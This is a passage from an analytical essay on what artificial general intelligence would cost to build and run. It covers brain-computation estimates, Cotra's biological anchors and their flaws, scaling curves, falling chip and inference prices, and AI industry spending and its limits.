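Mahoney sets a similarly high bar by judging AI on how much human work it has replaced, remarking that it had not noticeably affected the job market by the end of 2025. But AI can take over work without changing employment figures. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, in which one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. A person can give AI many such tasks without anyone losing a job, especially if the AI cannot do the rest of the colleague's work.

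The survey does not measure jobs lost, so Mahoney's remark could still be right. But the survey is some evidence that price is not what limits the use of AI for tasks that current models can do. If AI were too expensive, employers would try it and then go back to people because people were cheaper. In any case, an unchanged job market would be weak evidence of what AGI costs to develop.

Slow adoption does point to costs that both Mahoney's calculation and the price of training leave out. A hospital that wanted AI to handle its patient records would have to connect it to old software, check its work, retrain staff and settle who was legally responsible for errors. Similar costs in every workplace could make up a large part of the cost of full automation, but the developer of the first general system would not have to pay them.

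Slow adoption would not necessarily keep the effects small either. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham supposes that an AGI able to do every human task, including physical ones through a robot, doubles the economy's potential output every year. He also assumes that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate that would normally take twenty years to close half of it. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, so actual output more than doubles even at this slow rate. The yearly doubling is a very strong assumption, but if it held, the economy would change within a few years even with employers adopting AGI as slowly as they adopted earlier technologies.

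## How much computation human-level ability needs

Nobody knows how much computation a machine needs to match a person, but researchers have two ways of estimating it. Some estimate how many operations a computer would have to perform to do what the human brain does. Others measure how much AI systems improve as developers use more computation, and extend the trend. Both methods have produced cost estimates ranging from what a very large company could pay to more than a quadrillion dollars.

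### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Open Philanthropy, 2020). He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

Carlsmith gave most weight to counting the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. On average a neuron fires an electrical pulse, or spike, between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of what one spike does to the next neuron takes about one operation. He allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

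The brain also learns, and its cells communicate in other ways, such as by releasing slow-acting chemicals. Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning, though he is unsure. He expects the other kinds of signalling to add little, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

As a check, Carlsmith looked at programs that already do part of the brain's work. The image recogniser EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If recognising pictures as well as a person does takes 100 times more computation, and the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, then matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his values for these two inputs "very made-up". Similar calculations based on the retina range from 10¹² to 10²⁰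 FLOP/s.

Mahoney bases his figure on language. He assumes that a tenth of the brain handles it, and estimates that predicting text as well as a person would take 10¹⁴ operations per character. At the 14 characters a second of ordinary speech, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for the whole brain. His 2013 essay implies the same number, since 10²⁶ operations a second divided among 7.2 billion people is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ each.

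Other estimates are much higher. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At 2015 prices, hardware that fast would have cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion. At the upper end, a single artificial brain would have cost thirty times Mahoney's estimate for replacing everybody. AI Impacts also compared brains and computers by how quickly they move information around a network, which gave a much narrower range of $200 million to $7 billion.

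Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a figure of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ for the brain, up to a million times Carlsmith's central estimate, but they allow for AGI needing far less. Their 80% confidence range for what AGI would need extends down to about 10¹⁶.

The estimate depends largely on how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce. If a spike's effect amounts to adding one number to another, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than enough. But some researchers have needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron accurately, and Carlsmith notes that running such a network for every neuron could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

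That does not mean AGI would need 10²¹. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, a program might do a neuron's job without copying how the neuron does it.

The highest figures also come close to a physical limit, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. On the brain's 20 watts, even an ideal computer could perform only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ if it multiplied numbers as current chips do. The brain might compute in a way that avoids this limit, so the limit does not rule out 10²¹. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement was far lower.

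If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, one artificial brain could run on a single H100 chip, which costs about $30,000. Computers that fast existed well before 2020, but nobody had such a system to run on them, so the larger question is how much computation it would take to train one.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when someone could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from AGI, though such a model would probably have to be about as capable as a person. Her forecast used six guesses, called "biological anchors", about how much computation the training would take.

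The simplest guess is that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or by about age 32. That is only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Cotra thought this guess was too low, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She raised it to about 10²⁸, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

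Cotra had compared machines with their counterparts in nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later quoted a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who objected that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI.

Evolution gives the largest anchor. Natural selection has already shaped a child's brain, and one could count that as part of the training. Cotra estimated how long animals with neurons have existed (10¹⁶ seconds), how many were alive at a time (10²⁰) and how much each one's nervous system computed (10⁵ FLOP/s, about that of a nematode, a tiny worm). The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests lowering it to 1.8 × 10⁴⁰, which makes little difference on this scale.

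Three other anchors start from a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. Cotra assumed that it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure, and about 10¹⁵ parameters, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Its training would then take roughly

*10³⁰ × H FLOP*

where *H* is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model learning to finish sentences gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion.

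Chinchilla offers a rough check on the estimates for shorter horizons. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio a model with 10¹⁵ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, that would take about 10³² FLOP, which matches Cotra's figure for a short horizon.

The last anchor assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but gets feedback only after years of experience, as evolution does. Training the model would then take 10³³ FLOP.

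Alexander reports that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The table uses that price and Epoch AI's summary of the anchors.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | $100 billion |
| Neural network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | $1 quadrillion |
| Genome | 10³³ | $10 quadrillion |
| Neural network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | $300 quadrillion |
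| Neural network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | $100,000 quadrillion |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | $1 billion quadrillion |

Repeating evolution would cost over eight billion years of today's world output. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65%, so her main guesses implied a cost of a quadrillion dollars or more.

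Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020, and she never expected anyone to pay the resulting cost. She thought better methods and cheaper chips would lower it until some company could afford it, and she forecast a 50% chance of a transformative model by 2052.

### Where the forecast went wrong

By 2026 many forecasters expected AGI much sooner than 2052. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that Cotra got most of the model right. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was underestimating how quickly researchers would find ways to train equally good models with less computation. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

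Cotra's main evidence came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, with 44 times less computation. The requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed it would halve only every two to three years for human-level AI, because she thought efficiency would be harder to improve there than on a narrow, well-understood task.

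That adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the gains it measured to two changes that help large models far more than small ones, so a study of small image recognisers would have missed most of those gains.

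Small differences in annual growth become very large over decades. Forecasters multiply computation by the gains from better methods to get what they call effective compute. Alexander says that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises a later model by Tom Davidson, raises his assumed growth from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold.

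GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle neural network anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 300 billion times more. If training computation grew 2.5-fold a year from 2020, it would reach that level in 29 years, in 2049. At 3.6-fold a year it would take 21 years (2041), and at 10.7-fold, 11 years (2031). John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Alexander had tested Cotra's model in 2022. He changed the weights on the anchors and assumed that companies would be less willing to spend, computing prices would fall more slowly and methods would improve faster. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the forecast look more reliable than it was.

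*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the method itself was bad, not just one of its inputs. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, because some errors cancel out. Five such guesses typically give an answer within a factor of five. But prehistoric worms may have nothing to do with how much computation AI needs, in which case averaging a guess based on them with other guesses doesn't help. The post also says bio anchors missed a change in how AI improves, which came when developers found that AI models do much better if they work longer on a problem before answering.

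The criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, but dropping it would hardly change the forecast. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the result is close to the middle anchor's. He also considers longer thinking too small a change to explain Cotra's error. He is unsure whether her anchors were well chosen or lucky, and a corrected date of 2030 cannot settle that question until it is known whether AGI arrived as forecast.

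How the cost changed matters more to the quadrillion-dollar claim than the date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a project that costs $300 quadrillion can become affordable for one company in a decade or so.

### What more computation buys

The second way to estimate the computation needed starts from measured progress. On many AI tasks, results improve steadily as developers add computation, but each improvement takes far more computation than the last.

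With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points to a model's test score. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train scores 50, and each tenfold increase adds 5 points. Training a model that scores 80 would then cost $1 trillion, and reaching 95 would take nine tenfold increases, or $1 quadrillion. If each increase added 10 points instead, reaching 95 would cost about $30 billion. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many points each increase adds and on what score counts as human level.

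Mahoney's evidence for logarithmic returns comes from his compression benchmark, in which the programs he tested used up to 32 gigabytes of memory and between 1 and a million operations per character. His target of 10¹⁴ operations per character is 100 million times the most he had measured. He judged that the best programs had about a toddler's command of language and lacked the grammar needed to understand mathematics or software.

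Language models have since covered about half that distance. Chinchilla uses roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ operations per character, about 3,000 times fewer than Mahoney's target, and it can already write fluent paragraphs on most subjects. A large gain in ability can improve prediction only slightly. For example, a program that learns to multiply will predict only a few characters better in a billion characters of Wikipedia, so its compression score will hardly change.

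Many other measurements fit a power law, in which reducing the error by a given proportion always multiplies the computation needed by the same factor. If the exponent is α, halving the error takes 2^α times as much computation. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated this exponent for several tasks from 1,058 research papers.

Theory suggests that α should be at least 4. Errors shrink at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving them takes at least four times as much data. Thompson and colleagues assume that the model must grow in proportion to the data, so it must also be four times as large. Training a model four times as large on four times as much data takes 16 (2⁴) times the computation.

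The measured exponents were much higher. For ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, the exponent was about 9 by one method and 14 by another. An exponent of 14 means halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much computation. The exponent was around 50 for finding objects in pictures, translating text and picking out names in text, so halving the error in those tasks would take about 10¹⁵ times as much.

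Thompson and colleagues then estimated what lower error rates would cost. The best ImageNet programs were wrong 11.5% of the time and cost about $1 million to train. Cutting the error rate to 5% would cost $100 billion, and cutting it to 1% would cost $100,000 quadrillion. On COCO, a test of finding and outlining objects in everyday photographs, reducing the error rate from 46.7% to 30% would cost $1 quadrillion. These were the lower estimates. A second type of curve fitted the data about as well and gave a cost of $10,000 quadrillion to reach 5% on ImageNet.

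They presented the figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and argued that progress would otherwise stall. They did not expect anyone to spend that much.

The methods did become more efficient. In 2022 a Google model called CoCa reduced the ImageNet error to 9.0%. According to the power-law curve, reaching that error rate should have cost about $30 million. Google trained CoCa on 2,048 chips for about five days, which would have cost under $1 million at the prices it charged customers.

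The projection for COCO was much further off. In 2023 a program called Co-DETR reduced the error to 34%, most of the way to the quadrillion-dollar target. On the same curve, that should have cost a few trillion dollars, far more than the world had ever spent on AI.

Neither program reached the targets of 5% and 30%, and some of the remaining error comes from mislabeled images rather than a lack of computation. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong, so even a program that named every object correctly would have some answers marked as mistakes.

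The curves failed because they described the methods researchers were using at the time. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better methods were worth as much as ten times the computation, but even that would not come close to explaining Co-DETR. A measured power law is useful for predicting what a somewhat larger version of the same system will do, but it is a poor guide to how much computation a goal many powers of ten away will need, because researchers will have changed the system long before they get there.

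### How current models compare

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest models of late 2026 took around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

The growth has been uneven. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model was about 100 times larger than the one before until GPT-5, released in 2025, broke the pattern. Continuing the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. A commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that the main stage of training has grown only 10 to 25 times since the original GPT-4 in 2023, and that notably larger models did not appear until late 2025.

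Even so, the models became much more capable. In his February 2026 review, Alexander noted that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours. By December the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

These models have used thousands of times more computation than a brain performs while growing up, and they still cannot do everything an educated adult can. So Cotra was right to think 10²⁴ FLOP too low, at least for the methods developers have used so far. But 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP has been enough for a large share of intellectual work, and it is 20,000 times less than her short-horizon anchor and six million times less than the middle one.

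Her anchors assume 2020 methods, so it is fairer to compare them with effective compute. If methods have become three times as efficient every year since then, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP now is equivalent to about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020. That is well above the lifetime anchor and about one-thirtieth of the short-horizon anchor. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of efficiency gains nearly tenfold.

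The lifetime anchor was also the only one that a company could have paid for at 2020 prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the anchor's $100 billion is about two and a half years of spending.

Current models are also evidence about how much computation it takes to run a human-level system. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token and writes 100 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can type, needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is within Carlsmith's range and at least 500,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain. Work that today's models cannot do may take much more computation, but writing, programming and answering questions evidently do not require 10²⁰ operations a second.

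## How fast the price of computation and of AI falls

Any estimate of what AGI would cost applies only to a particular year. MIT FutureTech calculated what it would have cost to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus, which takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, on computers from different periods.

In 1946 the best machine available was ENIAC, the first programmable, general-purpose electronic computer, which performed about 500 operations a second. Building it cost $487,000, and running it at full power for nine years would have cost about half that. The total is roughly $12 million in today's money for 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which an H100 can perform in less than a thousandth of a second. Performing 10²⁶ operations would have taken 700 trillion ENIACs and cost about nine million quadrillion dollars.

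On Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, the same training would have cost $12 billion. Today a developer can rent an H100 chip for about $1.50 an hour. At that price, the training costs $105 million if the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed.

Between 1946 and 2012, the cost of computation fell by about a third each year on average. At that pace, such a model would have cost a quadrillion dollars in the mid-1980s, nearly ten million times what it would cost now.

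This calculation covers only hardware. It supposes that the engineers of 1946 already had today's training methods and an internet's worth of digital text.

### Four rates of change

Four trends determine how quickly a cost estimate goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) tracks two of them: how much computing power a dollar buys and how much developers spend on the largest training runs. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four earlier estimates of the third, algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation developers need to reach a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the fourth, how fast the price of a fixed level of ability is falling.

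| Trend | Change per year | Plausible range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | Rises 1.49-fold | 1.36 to 1.66 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Rises 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | Tadepalli |
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Falls 5- to 10-fold | 2.4 to 26 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of the largest training runs | Rises 3.5-fold | 2.7 to 4 | Epoch AI |

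The chip figure comes from sales estimates for 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The computing power a dollar bought grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. New chips cost more, but performance has risen much faster than price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful.

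These are purchase prices and rated speeds, so a developer's actual costs may not fall at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. But operations per dollar can understate progress in running models, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

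The estimates for algorithmic efficiency are much less certain, and Tadepalli notes that they differ by a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models' results from many tests on one scale of ability and arrives at about sixfold. With training computation held constant, the best models gained 0.297 units of ability a year. Multiplying the computation by *e*, or about 2.72, adds 0.168 units. A year of better methods was therefore worth 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, such multiplications:

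*e*^1.77 ≈ 6

The same paper gives a higher rate of about ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, for just the models that used the most efficient methods of their time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree closely, with the computation needed halving every six, seven and a half, or eight months. The agreement may be partly luck, because one estimate is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, another is about training models, and the third is about running them.

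The average could also be a poor guide to the next few years. At the scale of 2023's models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have helped only as much as using 20 times the computation, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a typical decade. If progress depends on a few discoveries like the transformer, it could stall for years and then jump.

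The growth in training spending follows largely from the growth in computation and the fall in its price. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year (Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold). Each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation every year, so spending has to grow about 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4-fold, a year, which is close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) had put the growth at about 2.8-fold.

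Training costs may have grown more slowly recently. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year, the most expensive run would have cost about sixty times as much as GPT-4's by mid-2026. But developers publish little about their newest models, so the largest runs may not be known.

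All these figures cover only the final training run, and leave out failed experiments, salaries and the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used such figures to forecast when a single run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of American output. Extending the trend gave 2032, but the author's best guess was 2040, because he expected spending to grow more slowly as the sums became larger.

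### What a given ability costs

An employer who wants a contract checked cares more about the price of a proper check than about the price of chips. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure something close to this, using three tests of AI models: graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics problems (AIME), and fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified).

They collected the prices that AI providers charged per token between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived copies of a price-comparison website. They multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a test to get the cost of running the whole test. This matters because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens. For GPQA-Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

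They then fitted an equation of this form:

*log(cost of test) = a + b × (score) + c × (time)*

Here the score is on a transformed scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The key number, *c*, measures how fast the cost changes for models with the same score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score when they came out.

The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME. Some of the fall might have come from companies cutting their profit margins, so Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many providers compete to offer these models, their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The researchers then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices, and treated the remainder as the effect of better algorithms.

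| Yearly fall in price | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| 90% confidence interval | 2.4 to 11.5 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The parts multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. Better algorithms mattered most on both tests, and at almost the same rate.

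The price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest scores, and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. This suggests that the price of AGI could fall quickly too, since AGI would start among the highest-scoring models.

The evidence is weaker for practical work. On SWE-bench Verified the price fell 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate uses only 13 prices and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. The threefold estimate for algorithms also depends on counting only the best-value models, so it does not describe the typical model. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues think, plausibly, that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed.

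### Why the best model keeps getting more expensive

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen because each year's best model is a new one, often larger than its predecessor and working longer on each question. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, the best answer costs ten times as much as before.

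Suppose the best model of one year can complete a test for $10. If the price of a given score keeps falling tenfold a year and the price of running the best model keeps rising threefold a year, then two years later a buyer satisfied with the original score would pay 10 cents for the test, while one who wanted the best model would pay $90.

Some of the improvement in AI has come from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, best-value models improved on GPQA-Diamond at about half the rate as when cost could vary. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

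Lower prices also encourage people to use more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

If prices keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, an AGI that at first costs $1,000 an hour to run would cost $10 an hour after two to three years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that Muse, its personal AI agent, takes a great deal of computation to run but should become more than ten times cheaper within a year.

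### Hardware for eight billion brains

The falling price of chips makes a large difference to the cost of replacing everybody. Call hardware that performs as many operations a second as a human brain a brain-equivalent. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 is enough, and in 2023 it cost about $30,000. One for each of the world's eight billion people would have cost

*8 billion × $30,000 = $240 trillion*

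or about two years of today's world output. This is already less than a quarter of Mahoney's figure.

Ten years of improvement at 49% a year would make computing power 54 times cheaper (1.49¹⁰). The same hardware would then cost about $4.5 trillion, or $560 per person. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval, the cost would range from $1.5 trillion to $11 trillion.

Mahoney's own estimate of the brain's computing power is 14 times as high, at 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that estimate, the hardware would have cost $3.4 quadrillion in 2023, but the price would still fall to about $62 trillion by 2033.

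Chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity, which add to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts and computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, eight billion H100s would need around 9,000 gigawatts, about two and a half times the electricity the world now generates.

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, including its chips, and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At those prices, 9,000 gigawatts would cost about $340 trillion to build and $8 trillion a year to run. The chips would become cheaper faster than the buildings and power supply, although newer chips also use less power per operation. The owners would also have to replace the chips regularly, as Google expects its servers to last six years.

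Other omissions make the estimate too high. A chip can run nonstop, or 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so one chip could cover the hours of more than four people. Replacing the world's 3.3 billion workers, rather than duplicating everyone alive, would take about 750 million chips, which would have cost $23 trillion in 2023. If the chips ran at only 40% of their rated speed, as MIT FutureTech assumes for training, the cost would be about $56 trillion.

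None of this includes the cost of training the system or building robots. But if the software existed, even the most expensive version of the 2033 hardware would cost far less than a quadrillion dollars.

### What companies have spent so far

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. At its current rate, Anthropic would take about 25,000 years to spend a quadrillion dollars.

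The companies that build most of the data centres spend far more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720–740 billion in capital in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks they could spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the analysts TrendForce expect these four companies, Oracle and four Chinese companies to invest a total of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

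Total spending on AI over all years depends on what counts as AI. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives its total in the title. Fitzgerald counts more than $2 trillion in capital spending by the four American companies over their whole history, but this includes things like Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $355 billion for AI chips alone from 2023 through 2025.

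| Spending | Amount | Share of $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive known training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Less than 0.0001% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | 0.001% |
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2023–2025 | $355 billion | 0.04% |
| Capital spending by nine cloud companies, 2026 | $957 billion | 0.1% |
| Big tech's spending on AI infrastructure to July 2026 | Over $1 trillion | 0.1% |
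| All capital spending ever by the four American companies | Over $2 trillion | 0.2% |

Most of this money did not go towards building AGI. The five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they used part of that to serve customers. The table also leaves out some costs, such as researchers' salaries and payments to human experts for training data.

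The abilities of current models have cost at most $2 trillion, or 0.2% of a quadrillion dollars, even if all spending on warehouses is counted as AI research. AGI could still be expensive, because the remaining work could cost far more than the work already done.

### What could stop the trends

The rapid growth in computation cannot last long without enormous economic growth. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year from $40 billion, it would exceed today's world output in about six years. MIT FutureTech calculates that spending on training the largest models would pass world output by 2040 if it kept growing at its recent rate.

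Leading developers have grown this quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%. After that, they could not grow faster than the total. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from around a trillion dollars. At 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49), investment would reach today's world output in about five years.

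Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found that the main obstacles to making more chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. Manufacturers can build more factories, but this takes years.

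Developers have also increased computation by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. The length of the largest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months by around 2027. Rather than train for longer than that, a developer would usually do better to start later with better chips and methods. To keep computation growing at the same rate afterwards, developers would have to add chips faster.

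Electricity supply is another limit. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept tripling each year from 1.9 gigawatts, by about 2032 it would need all the electricity the world now generates. A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build.

The money could run out sooner. After paying for their investments, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion in cash left over from the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. In the latest quarter, all but Microsoft had a shortfall. Before GPT-5 came out, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that each generation of models must either attract enough investment to pay for the next or make the next one cheaper to build. If it does neither, he wrote, the boom fades, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. Even then, he expected larger models to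 arrive, but decades later.

So far investors have been willing to lend the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that they lent nearly $50 billion for an expansion Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion went to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic in return for five years of payments. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the rest, which would be repaid last. The other $15.2 billion paid for five data centres, with similar support from Google.

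Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The revenue figures support this, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026). But the loans depend on that growth continuing, and on companies such as Broadcom and Google being able to cover the losses if it doesn't.

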